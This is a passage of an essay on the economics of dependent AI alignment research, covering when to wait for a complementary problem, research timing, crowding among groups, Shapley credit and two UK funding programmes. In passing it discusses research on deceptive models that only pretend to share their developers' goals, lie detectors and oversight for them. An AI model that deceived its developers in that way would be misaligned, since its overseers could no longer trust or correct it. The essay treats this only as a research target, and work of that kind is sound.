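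An owner who preserves the land now can choose the better use later, once the facts are known, but development can't be undone. Analysts miss this advantage if they compare the uses using average future benefits, as Fisher admits he did. In this model, option value is the average payoff from choosing after the facts are known, minus the payoff from the best choice based on today's averages.

Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to companies. A firm that could build a factory now or next year holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building now uses up the option, so the factory's value has to exceed its cost by at least the value of the option.

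Waiting has option value only if the decision can't be undone and people learn something during the delay. The OECD gives fishing fleets as an example of a hard-to-reverse investment, because a trawler isn't much use for anything but fishing. Years spent on A are at least as hard to recover. It is less certain that a group will learn anything about B by waiting, and if it expects to know no more next year than it does today, it gains nothing from the delay.

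### The waiting rule

Suppose b is 30%, solving both problems is worth S = 100, and A costs c = 10. A is worth nothing without B. If the group starts now, it will certainly finish A before the deadline. In a year everyone will know whether B will be solved. If the group waits until then to start, it has a chance q of finishing A in time.

Starting now is worth

b × S − c = 30 − 10 = 20

A group that waits spends the 10 only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

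b × (q × S − c) = 30q − 3

Waiting is therefore better if

(1 − b) × c > b × S × (1 − q)

The left side is the work that waiting saves if B fails, and the right side is the payoff that the delay loses if B succeeds. Here the saving is 7 and the loss is 30 × (1 − q), so waiting is better only if q is above about 77%.

| Choice | Value if q is 90% | Value if q is 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start now | 20 | 20 |
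| Wait, then start only if the news is good | 24 | 18 |
| Commit today to starting in a year | 17 | 11 |

Looking before deciding is worth 7 more than committing today to start in a year, whatever q is, and this difference is Arrow and Fisher's option value. Dixit and Pindyck's measure compares the best plan with the best the group could do if it had to decide today, so it is 4 when q is 90% and zero when q is 70%. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that Arrow and Fisher's measure gives the value of learning for someone who has already held back, while Dixit and Pindyck's gives the net value of holding back. A group that considered only Arrow and Fisher's measure would wait in both cases, which would be a mistake when q is 70%.

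The q that waiting needs depends heavily on b.

| Chance that B is solved (b) | q needed if A costs 10 | q needed if A costs 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 43% | Any; starting now has a net value of −5 |
| 30% | 77% | 53% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 70% | 96% | 91% |

So waiting suits expensive work whose complementary problem will probably go unsolved. If B is likely to be solved, the group will probably do A anyway, so it gains little by waiting. In the top right cell, waiting is also better than abandoning A if q is above 20%.

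The threshold also depends on what A does without B. If A alone does harm of 10, waiting avoids that harm as well as the cost, so the threshold for q falls to 53%. If A alone has a payoff of 5, the threshold rises to 88%. If that payoff is 10 or more, A is worth its cost even without B, so the group should start without waiting.

The assumption most likely to mislead people is that they will know in a year whether B will be solved. Suppose the year instead brings a test of an oversight method, with a good result in 80% of the cases where B will be solved and in 20% of those where it won't. A good result then raises b from 30% to 63%, and a bad one lowers it to about 10%. Some groups will start A after a good result even though B won't be solved, and others will drop A after a bad result even though B will be. With a test this accurate, waiting beats starting now only if q is above 99%.

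News may also be slow. If the deadline has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, a year's delay cuts the chance of finishing A in time by a fifth, so q is 80%, which is just enough to justify waiting. If the news takes two years, q is 64% and the group should start now. This calculation assumes that S already allows for the risk that time runs out even if the group starts today.

Sometimes a group can't begin A without B's answer. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, the missing answer is how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. The post's author refuses to share opinions about this even with other safety researchers, since correct ones might bring AGI sooner. On this view, anyone whose safety research needs the answer should work on something else until an AI researcher publishes it. The group doesn't need the waiting rule in this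 case, because it can't start A and would do harm by speeding up B.

### Uncertainty that only research clears

A group that works only on A can learn about B by waiting, but what it learns about A depends on its own work. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) draws this distinction for large projects such as nuclear power plants. A company can learn about the prices of labour and materials by waiting, because they change whether or not it is building, but it learns how difficult the plant is to build only by building it.

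Pindyck gives a small example of each. In one, a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next year it will cost either $2 or $4 with equal probability. Investing today gains $0.20. Waiting gains $0.60 on average, because the company invests only if the cost falls. In the other, a project pays $2.80, and its first phase costs $1. There is then a 50% chance that the project is finished and a 50% chance that it needs another phase costing $4. Waiting doesn't help the company find out which. Starting is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40, because the company can stop if a second phase is needed. If it had to finish the project, its expected cost would be $3 and its expected loss $0.20.

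*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) makes a similar point about oil exploration. A seismic test doesn't change how much oil is in the ground, but it can be worth paying for even when drilling looks unprofitable on average. The paper also derives an exact rule for projects that people can review continuously, assuming that the benefit is normally distributed and that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. If the standard deviation of the benefit is more than about 1.25 times the expected cost of finishing, starting can be right even when the expected benefit before costs is zero. For example, this condition holds for a project with an expected cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 13.

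This applies to A when the main doubt is whether A can be done. Suppose the chance that A is possible is only one in four. With b at 30%, committing to all of A now has a net value of −2.5. But if the first tenth of the work would show whether A is possible, doing that tenth first and stopping if A is impossible has a net value of about +4. A group would therefore be making a mistake if it rejected A because committing to the whole project has a negative net value.

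It may still be better to wait for B before running even the first stage. If q is 90%, waiting for B and then running the first stage is worth nearly 6. The case for starting at once is strongest when the first stage shortens the later work, or when its result is also relevant to B, as the 2017 result on Qbert was.

### Ord's reasons for early and late work

Timing also matters for reasons other than news about B. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) lists one general reason to leave work until later and four reasons to do some of it early.

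The reason to wait is that people predict distant problems poorly. Someone who spends a decade on a risk may find that it was the wrong risk, that they worked on the wrong part of it, or that others would have done the work anyway. A group doing dependent work must also guess what form B's solution will take. A team could spend years improving reward models that learn from choices between two answers, and then find that the best oversight method produces probabilities or written criticisms.

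Ord thinks changing course is worth more the earlier it happens, since people then waste less time going the wrong way. For dependent work, this favours early experiments that could show that the whole plan won't work, such as Gao and colleagues' study with a gold model.

Self-improvement, such as learning a skill or making an organisation run better, also brings benefits for longer if it is done early. Ord puts growth in the same group. An hour spent early on bringing people into a field might lead to a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse. A group that may have to give up A should prefer skills and recruits that it could move to B. Software for training AI on expensive judgements would be useful with several oversight methods, while a tool built for one kind of reward model might stop being useful when that model is no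 longer used.

These investments need time to pay off, and Ord wrote when there seemed to be plenty of it. The survey he used gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. He thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much now as later. If the deadline could come before 2029, there is much less reason to invest first and do research afterwards. For comparison, money earning 3% a year doubles in about 23 years but grows by only 9% in three. *Under what conditions should humans stop pursuing technical AI safety careers?* (2025) suggests that short timelines reduce the value of training new researchers more than the value of research under way, because trainees may not be ready until after AI can do the job. Ord also expected the best career advice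 to shift towards specialist technical work as the risk came closer.

Ord's remaining reason for starting early is serial depth, meaning that some research has to go through stages in order, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. He was least sure of this reason because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of two years at most.

### Research that takes a fixed number of years

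Nate Soares, the critic who expects a sharp left turn, takes serial depth much more seriously. In his toy example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four parts that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if that somehow gets all 900 person-years of parallel work done.

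A group responsible for one of those four parts can wait one year and still finish, but if it waits two, q drops to zero.

Soares thinks studying the behaviour of existing AI is the easiest work to divide among many people. He expects theoretical work to be the slowest, because fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and it can take a new generation to replace them. If alignment needs three such replacements, he doubts any number of researchers could make them in five years.

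AI-assisted research in 2026 challenges this view, because AI proofs of long-open conjectures show that some very hard thinking can happen much faster than it used to. But people had already stated those conjectures precisely, and in Soares's account the slow part is working out what to state.

David Africa makes roughly this division in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). In March he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, such as running a defined experiment or proving a lemma with a clear strategy. He expected AI to help by a factor of perhaps two with turning vague worries into precise questions, such as defining deceptive alignment (an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals) exactly enough to test for it. He expected no big jump in that help within 18 months. He expected choosing which directions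 are worth pursuing to be automated last.

Suppose that one of Soares's 25-year parts consists of 15 years of proofs, experiments and writing and 10 years of finding the right questions. If AI makes the proofs, experiments and writing 20 times as fast and the search for questions twice as fast, the part takes 5.75 years. Making the first kind of work instantaneous would save only another nine months. Making the search for questions ten times as fast, rather than twice, would reduce the total to 1.75 years.

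Soares's 25 years is therefore probably too long for AI-assisted research, but nearly six years is still too long if the deadline falls before 2029. Africa's factor of two is a rough guess based on little data, and his suggestion that theoretical work might lag behind experiments by 6 to 12 months looks cautious after the mathematical results later in the year. He also says that a better way to check claims about alignment could abruptly change his forecast. Until somebody shows a large speed-up in choosing the questions, a group whose part of A is mostly conceptual has a good reason to start before B is solved.

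### Leaving A for AI to do

If AI can soon do most of A's technical work, a group might postpone A even if it were sure that B would be solved. Suppose A would cost 2 next year instead of 10. Waiting is then worth b × (q × S − 2), and the minimum q that justifies waiting falls from 77% to 69%. If A cost nothing next year, the minimum would fall only to 67%, because a group that waits pays for A only if B is solved, which happens in three cases out of ten.

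Speed matters more than price. If people would take three years to do A and next year's AI would take three months, a group that waits a year for the AI still finishes 21 months sooner than one that starts today. Waiting then doesn't reduce the chance that A will be ready in time, at least if the AI arrives on schedule.

When B is scalable oversight, postponing A so that AI can do the work also adds little risk. People can safely use AI's work on A only if they can judge it, which takes scalable oversight, and A would be worth nothing without that anyway. Postponement adds more risk for a project like the lie detector, whose B is a way of repairing deceptive models. Suppose there is a 30% chance of finding such a repair and an independent 50% chance of getting reliable AI researchers. A postponed detector needs both, so the chance that its requirements are met falls from 30% to 15%.

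The main argument against postponement is that AI's output may depend on what people already understand. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two models. In the additive model, human and AI research are summed, so ten person-years of work now would be 1% of a total that is mostly AI's work. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI, so a 10% gain in their understanding now would mean 10% more useful research from every AI later. One reader supported the multiplicative model, having found language models useful only for questions whose answers the reader almost knew already.

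*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* concludes that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can give future AI researchers something to develop. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. A commenter compared this to research on ageing, much of which involves following slow changes in people over many years. AI can quickly analyse records of those changes, but only if somebody started keeping them. An alignment group might likewise need to record how people's trust in AI advice changes over several years of use.

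Other commenters were less convinced. One thought short timelines made such long-term work about ten times less valuable, and pointed out that a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas. Another noted that the companies with the computing power would have to choose to pursue the agenda. Someone replied that outsiders could run the research themselves as long as at least one leading company kept selling access to its best models.

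Anthropic's AI agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which is some evidence against the multiplicative view. But the agents had good automatic tests, and human understanding could still matter a great deal where no such tests exist.

The AI may also fail to do the job. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that early AGI may be unable to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence quickly, and that building more capable AI to solve them brings a greater risk of catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith wants people to try very hard to automate alignment research, but in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he worries that the effort could fail because nobody gives it enough time, money, staff or computing power. A group that postpones A is relying on somebody to provide all of these during what may be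 a very busy few months.

It seems sensible to postpone little besides engineering that has a clear specification and a good test. A commenter on the essay about the two models would work in the meantime on three kinds of problem: those that prevent AI from being used safely for research, those that AI will be slow to help with, and those that a few years of human effort could turn into something AI can do. Scalable oversight belongs to the first group, so A's specialists may do more for A by helping with B, if they can learn how.

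### Between starting and waiting

*Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (Stolyarov and Jovanovic, 2000) shows that a single firm may do better to upgrade two inputs at different dates, even if each is useless without the other, when upgrading each has a fixed cost. The paper uses this to help explain why factories have spare capacity. For instance, because extending a building is disruptive, a company might build one larger than it first needs and fill it with machines over several years.

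An earlier paper, *Learning, Complementarities, and Asynchronous Use of Technology* (Jovanovic and Stolyarov, 1997), gives a reason that fits research more closely. If people need time to learn to use one input, buying the other at the same time ties up money in something that will sit partly idle. The paper reports that inputs were adopted at different times in car making, television broadcasting, electricity supply and railways. Azevedo and Paxson's *Uncertainty and Competition in the Adoption of Complementary Technologies* finds that upgrading both inputs at once is even less likely to be right when firms face uncertainty and competition.

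A group can therefore start the slow parts of A long before B is ready and leave the quick parts for later. In the running example, suppose a year of doing nothing reduces q to 70%. Keeping a small team at work for that year costs 2, which counts towards the total of 10, and keeps q at 90%. Writing a detailed plan instead costs 0.5, doesn't reduce the later work, and leaves q at 80%.

| Plan for the first year | Cost in that year | q | Net value |
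| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full work | 10 | 100% | 20 |
| Nothing | 0 | 70% | 18 |
| A written plan | 0.5 | 80% | 20.5 |
| A small team | 2 | 90% | 22.6 |

The small team is the best option because it protects most of the payoff for a fifth of the cost. With the other numbers unchanged, doing nothing is best if b is below 5%, a written plan from 5% to about 12%, and a small team from there to 44%. Above 44%, the group should start full work without waiting for news.

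A written plan is worth more if AI may later carry it out. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing research agendas and experimental protocols before AI can greatly speed up safety research, and setting firm limits on how much authority to give it. For reward modelling, the plan might specify which data to collect, what would count as success, and which results should stop the project. Somebody has to keep it up to date, since a plan based on last year's oversight methods may be worth very little.

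The group should decide in advance what would make it expand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that work on future problems may produce safeguards that nobody needs, and it leaves some risks until there is more evidence. It also rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. The 44% threshold shows how far short of conclusive the evidence can be. For a group developing reward models, several events could justify full work:

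- An oversight method passes a hard test, such as letting non-experts judge finished research that they couldn't have judged alone. The imperfect test described above would raise b from 30% to 63%, well over the threshold. A failure would lower it to about 10% and leave a written plan as the best choice.
- The deadline looks closer. If even the small team can now keep q only at 80%, the threshold for full work drops from 44% to 29%, and a group that puts b at 30% should expand without any good news about B.
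- People working on B settle what kind of judgements their method will produce, so A's researchers no longer have to guess what to build for.
- AI agents become able to do most of the remaining engineering, and people can check the results. If that cuts the cost of A to 2, starting is worth 28 and the group has little left to save by waiting.

Someone has to watch for these events, and the group needs money and people it can call on when one happens. If hiring takes nine months, a team that expects to expand in a year should start recruiting in about three months, probably before it knows whether B will be solved.

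## Dividing the work among research groups and funders

A group that waits for others to solve B assumes that somebody is working on it, but when groups choose their own problems, it may be that nobody is. They may all work on A because it is easier, or each may wait until another has succeeded. Economists have studied both failures among companies that need each other's inventions, and alignment researchers face some of the same incentives.

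### Crowding onto the easier problem

Choi and Gerlach (2011), in *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects*, give a small example. Two firms want to sell a product that is worth 1 and requires solutions to two problems, A and B. Each firm can work on one problem in each of two periods. An attempt on A always succeeds, and an attempt on B succeeds half the time. The first firm to solve a problem patents the solution, and a coin toss decides who gets the patent if both solve it at once. If each firm holds one patent, they share the profit equally.

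Suppose both firms start with A. One of them gets the patent, and both then try B, with a 3/4 chance that at least one succeeds. The firms began in the same position, so each expects half of that, or 12/32.

Suppose one firm starts with B instead. Half the time it succeeds at once and gets half the profit, which is worth 1/4 on average. If it fails, both firms try B in the second period. It then has a 3/8 chance of winning the patent on B and half the profit, which adds 3/32. Its total is 11/32, less than it would get by starting with A like its rival.

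| Choices in the first period | What each firm expects | Chance that both problems are solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both on A | 12/32 each | 3/4 |
| One on A, one on B | 17/32 for the firm on A, 11/32 for the firm on B | 7/8 |

Moving to B would cost a firm 1/32 and give its rival an extra 5/32. Because the product needs both patents, each earns half the profit no matter how hard it was to get, so the firm doesn't move. If the patent on B earned 55% of the profit, moving would pay.

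The bias remains when there are more firms. Suppose ten firms get one attempt each, and an attempt has a 50% chance of success on A and 10% on B. The best division is three firms on A and seven on B, which gives a 46% chance of solving both. But each firm on A would then expect more than twice as much profit as each firm on B, so firms would move to A until there were five on each problem, and the chance of solving both would fall to 40%. Choi and Gerlach prove that firms with one attempt split equally between the problems, whatever the chances of success. If firms get a second attempt, more than half start on A.

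Firms don't always crowd onto the same problem. In the game with two firms and two periods, both start with A only if an attempt on A has at least a 79% chance of success, and the threshold is higher if B's chance is far from 50%. When Choi and Gerlach remove the two-period limit, firms divide the problems between them if delay matters a lot to them and crowd onto A if it matters little.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

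In Choi and Gerlach's basic game, research costs nothing and either firm can try either problem. Denicolò and Biagi (2014), in *Timing of discovery and the division of profit with complementary innovation*, consider specialised firms that have to invest in research. Each firm then has a reason to wait until the others have succeeded, because its own work is wasted if they fail.

Suppose one group can work only on problem A and another only on problem B. Each attempt costs 10 and has a 50% chance of success. Solving both problems is worth 80, which the groups share equally. The group that goes first pays 10 for a one-in-four chance of 40, so on average it gains nothing. The other group starts only if the first succeeds. It then pays 10 for a 50% chance of 40, an average gain of 10. Because the first group succeeds half the time, going second is worth 5 on average. Both groups would therefore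 rather go second, and the programme may never begin even though it is worth 5 overall.

Denicolò and Biagi conclude that early innovators should get larger rewards than late ones. In this example, giving 50 to the group that goes first and 30 to the other makes both positions worth 2.5. They also find cases in which researchers should pursue innovations one at a time in a set order, even though each could be achieved independently, so getting everyone to start at once isn't always the right solution.

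However, rewarding whoever finishes first would make crowding worse. If the earlier patent earned 62.5% of the profit in the two-firm game, starting with B would be worth only about 10/32, while joining the rival on A would be worth 12/32. A funder should therefore pay more for B if groups can move between the problems, and more to whichever group has to go first if they can't.

### Credit in place of patents

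Alignment researchers compete mainly for credit, which brings them jobs and grants and works differently from a patent.

A good paper on A earns credit even if nobody ever solves B. Groups therefore have less reason to wait for others to go first, but also less reason to avoid crowding into A. A firm that patents A earns nothing until somebody solves B, so it has some interest in B getting attention, while a researcher with a well-cited paper on A doesn't need B to be solved. If A has an 80% chance of success and B has 30%, a researcher who wants credit should choose B only if success there earns at least 2.7 times as much credit.

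Solving a famous hard problem could easily earn that much. Choi and Gerlach attribute crowding to rewards that don't depend on a project's difficulty, but science does give extra credit for difficulty, at least when someone succeeds. That credit is less reliable for partial progress. A team that spends two years finding out why a definition of honesty doesn't work may have very little to show a hiring committee, whereas everyone can see a five-point improvement on a benchmark.

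Choi and Gerlach's remedy doesn't carry over well to research credit. They show that giving rights to every firm that makes the same discovery at the same time stops both firms from starting with A. In the example, the value of starting together on A falls from 12/32 to 8/32, below the 10/32 from starting with B, because two firms that both own everything compete the profit away. But two teams that publish the same result in the same week usually share the credit rather than competing it away, and a share is worth about as much to each as an even chance of getting all of it.

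Another idea from the same paper applies better to alignment research. If B is hard, a firm that already holds the patent on A may gain by promising to take less than half the profit, so that others find B worth attempting. Choi and Gerlach suggest that this may explain why IBM once opened some of its patents to everyone. A reward-modelling team can do something similar by releasing its code and data and helping oversight researchers use them. Choi and Gerlach also warn that the prospect of such deals can make the easier problem even more attractive at the start.

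For research that gets published, crowding looks like a bigger danger than waiting. Waiting is more likely when the work is expensive and doesn't lead to papers, such as rebuilding a company's training system around an oversight method that doesn't work yet.

### Where the effort goes

Many groups worked on scalable oversight in 2026, so alignment researchers didn't simply crowd onto the easier problem of reward modelling. Within oversight, though, they seem to have crowded onto questions with known answers and failures that have good tests. This fits Soares's charge that the field avoids the hard part, but it may also be because researchers have to start where they can measure something.

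Grants also give mixed evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. Projects on most of these subjects can produce a test or a tool fairly soon. But the fund chose the subjects, so the list is evidence of one funder's priorities, not of what researchers would choose.

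However, the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is evidence that plenty of people will work on less popular problems if somebody pays them to. When it published its research agenda, UK AISI said it had deliberately picked areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and the winners include economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists.

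The same agenda shows how crowding can start unintentionally. It has many detailed questions on scalable oversight and debate because UK AISI's researchers and their collaborators had worked on those subjects. UK AISI warned readers not to take the detail as a sign of importance and planned to bring other areas up to the same level of detail. But it's much easier to write a proposal for a question that someone has already stated precisely, so the institute's past work can still draw applicants to the same subjects.

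A funder that wants to know whether B is neglected would also learn more from asking each team on A whose work it relies on than from counting projects by topic. SPAR (2026), a mentoring programme for new researchers, listed 137 projects for the spring. One of them, on detecting deception and power-seeking inside an AI agent, has three labels: alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. A count by label would include it three times, and none of the labels shows which other unsolved problem the project depends on.

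### Who gets the credit

Suppose a payoff of 100 depends on solving both problem A and problem B, and a different group solves each. Without the group that solved A, there would have been no payoff, so that group can claim to have produced all 100. The group that solved B can claim the same. If each group's funder accepts its claim, the funders together will report a benefit of 200 from work that produced 100.

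The usual way to divide such a total fairly is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953. It imagines the groups arriving in every possible order and gives each group the average of what it adds on arrival. Here the first arrival adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each group gets 50. For two groups, A's share is

½ × (v(A) − v(0)) + ½ × (v(AB) − v(B))

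In the earlier example, the lie detector added 10 without the repair method and 45 with it, so its share is the average, 27.5. The repair method's share is 22.5. The two shares sum to 50, the total that the projects added together.

A team's Shapley share also falls when other teams solve the same problem. If two teams have each solved A and one has solved B, the team on B gets 67 of the 100 and each team on A gets 17, because only one solution to A was needed. Splitting the 100 equally between the two problems would have given each A team 25. A funder that used Shapley shares to judge past grants would therefore give researchers some reason to leave a crowded problem.

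These shares are useful for evaluating past work because they add up to what the programme achieved. A funder can divide each group's share by its cost and compare the results without counting anything twice. But a funder who uses the shares to decide what to do next can go badly wrong, as in the following two cases, where each problem costs 60 to solve.

| Situation | Shapley share of the next project | Marginal value of the next project | Best decision |
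| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is already solved | 50, less than the cost | 100, more than the cost | Fund B and gain 40 |
| Neither is solved, and nobody else will fund either | 50 each, less than the cost | 0 for either one alone | Fund neither, since 120 is more than 100 |

In the first case, a funder who relied on the shares would turn down a project with a net gain of 40. The money spent on A is gone, so only the difference that solving B would make matters now. The earlier formula calculates the difference that work on A makes when nobody knows whether B will be solved.

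Marginal value can also mislead in the second case if there are two funders. Each may assume that the other will pay, value its own project at 100, and go ahead, so together they spend 120 to get 100. Each valuation would be right if the other project were certain to happen anyway, but each funder is going ahead only because it expects the other to. Funders in this position should compare the joint payoff with the joint cost before either commits.

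Shapley shares have other weaknesses as a way of rewarding people. They depend on how one counts the groups. If the A group splits its work into two grants, there are three necessary pieces instead of two, and the A group gets 67 instead of 50. If A succeeds but B fails, both shares are zero, however good the work on A was. It is fairer to judge the A group by what its work was worth when it began, given what people knew then about B.

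### Two public programmes

The Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI, both based in Britain, have handled dependencies very differently.

The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen its first 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability. It then helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans, including their theory of change, meaning the steps by which the research should lead to a good outcome. The theory of change is a natural place to record what other research a project depends on. But all five criteria can be scored one proposal at a time, so a proposal for A can score well on all five even if nobody has applied to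 work on B, the problem its payoff depends on.

A broad portfolio works best when the projects are substitutes. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, gave a similar reason for supporting the fund: "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". If six teams each have an independent 20% chance of success and any one success is enough, the chance of a payoff is 74%. If three teams work on problem A, the other three work on problem B, and the payoff requires at least one success on each, the chance is 24%. If all six work on A, the chance is zero because B remains unsolved.

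The project also shows why a group shouldn't count on later funding. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for the summer of 2026. The project's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now says applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. A team that had put off A until the second round, hoping for news about B, would have had no round to apply to.

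Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and its planners designed it around dependencies from the start. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI control something like a power grid only with a mathematical guarantee about the risk. This needed three pieces of work:

- Tools for describing the real world and the safety requirements mathematically, and for checking proofs about them.
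- Machine learning to help build those descriptions, find the proofs and train AI systems that could pass.
- Applications in which somebody would actually use the result.

Dalrymple thought that success in any one area would be valuable on its own, and that success in all three would show a path to safe AI of transformative power, which would make the areas complements.

The plan included several measures to make the teams' work fit together. Teams would use quarterly workshops to agree on formats for anything they exchanged. The applications teams would begin early, drafting models and requirements by hand before the tools existed, so that the toolmakers would learn what users needed. ARIA would judge theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work, and the machine learning by tests that the applications teams designed. The tools would be open source, with no patents unless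 the owner promised not to enforce them aggressively, partly because a patchwork of private rights would make the tools harder to use. That rule prevents the kind of hold-up that drives Choi and Gerlach's result.

ARIA had planned to give the machine-learning work to one organisation. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on proposals, then invited applications for a single £18 million grant by 1 October (ARIA, 2025). It never awarded the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. He told a colleague that he would most likely choose none of the applicants. The colleague asked why they didn't stop at once, and ARIA's chief executive agreed that they should.

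Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to the tools, as the earlier formula would recommend. ARIA's money would have made little difference to the machine learning, so D was small there. For the tools, b rose because somebody would probably supply the machine learning they needed. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced later in 2026 suggest that this forecast was right.

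The change removed one dependency but left the programme more reliant on another, the alignment of other people's AI. Dalrymple's plan required a secure organisation for the machine learning, with a board to decide what was safe to release, because the same methods could help people misuse AI. Companies that develop these abilities for their own reasons don't have to meet ARIA's conditions. Ammann also lists as an open question whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

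Ammann also says the plan changed because an international agreement to use gatekeepers had come to look less likely to be reached in time. ARIA's programme now aims to make society more resilient, which doesn't depend on such an agreement, and is starting with software that can withstand cyberattacks.

### A checklist for funders

A funder who wants to support dependent work can use these cases to plan its grants.

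- Make sure somebody funds both parts. This doesn't mean that every funder should divide its money equally. In the example with five firms on each problem, adding two more teams to A raises the chance of solving both from 40% to 41%, while adding them to B raises it to 51%. The funder should count what others already support and then fill the gap.
- Pay for early results without waiting for the joint payoff. In the waiting game, the group that went first needed a reward of 50 if both problems were solved. A payment of 25 for solving its own problem would be worth the same to it on average, and the funder would carry the risk that B fails. Where groups can choose their problem, the early payments should be larger for B. They should also cover convincing evidence that an approach can't work, since this saves the other group's time.
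- Set milestones that need both groups. Every six months, for instance, a reward-modelling team could train a small model on judgements from the oversight team's current method, and both could answer for the accuracy of the result on questions whose answers they hadn't seen. Somebody needs time and money to connect the two pieces, because neither group will get much credit for it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a similar arrangement for cybersecurity, in which teams work in eight-week cycles and a separate group attacks each system they build.
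- Agree at the start when to stop. One reason is bad news about B, and another is that somebody else is about to do the work, as with ARIA's machine learning. The threshold should fall as the work proceeds. If A is harmless, costs 10 and is worth 100 with B, it is worth starting when b is above 10%. Once the group has spent 6 of the 10, finishing is worthwhile when b is above 4%. The agreement should also cover what happens to the team on A if the funder cancels B, including how much notice it gets and whether it can move its remaining money to another problem.
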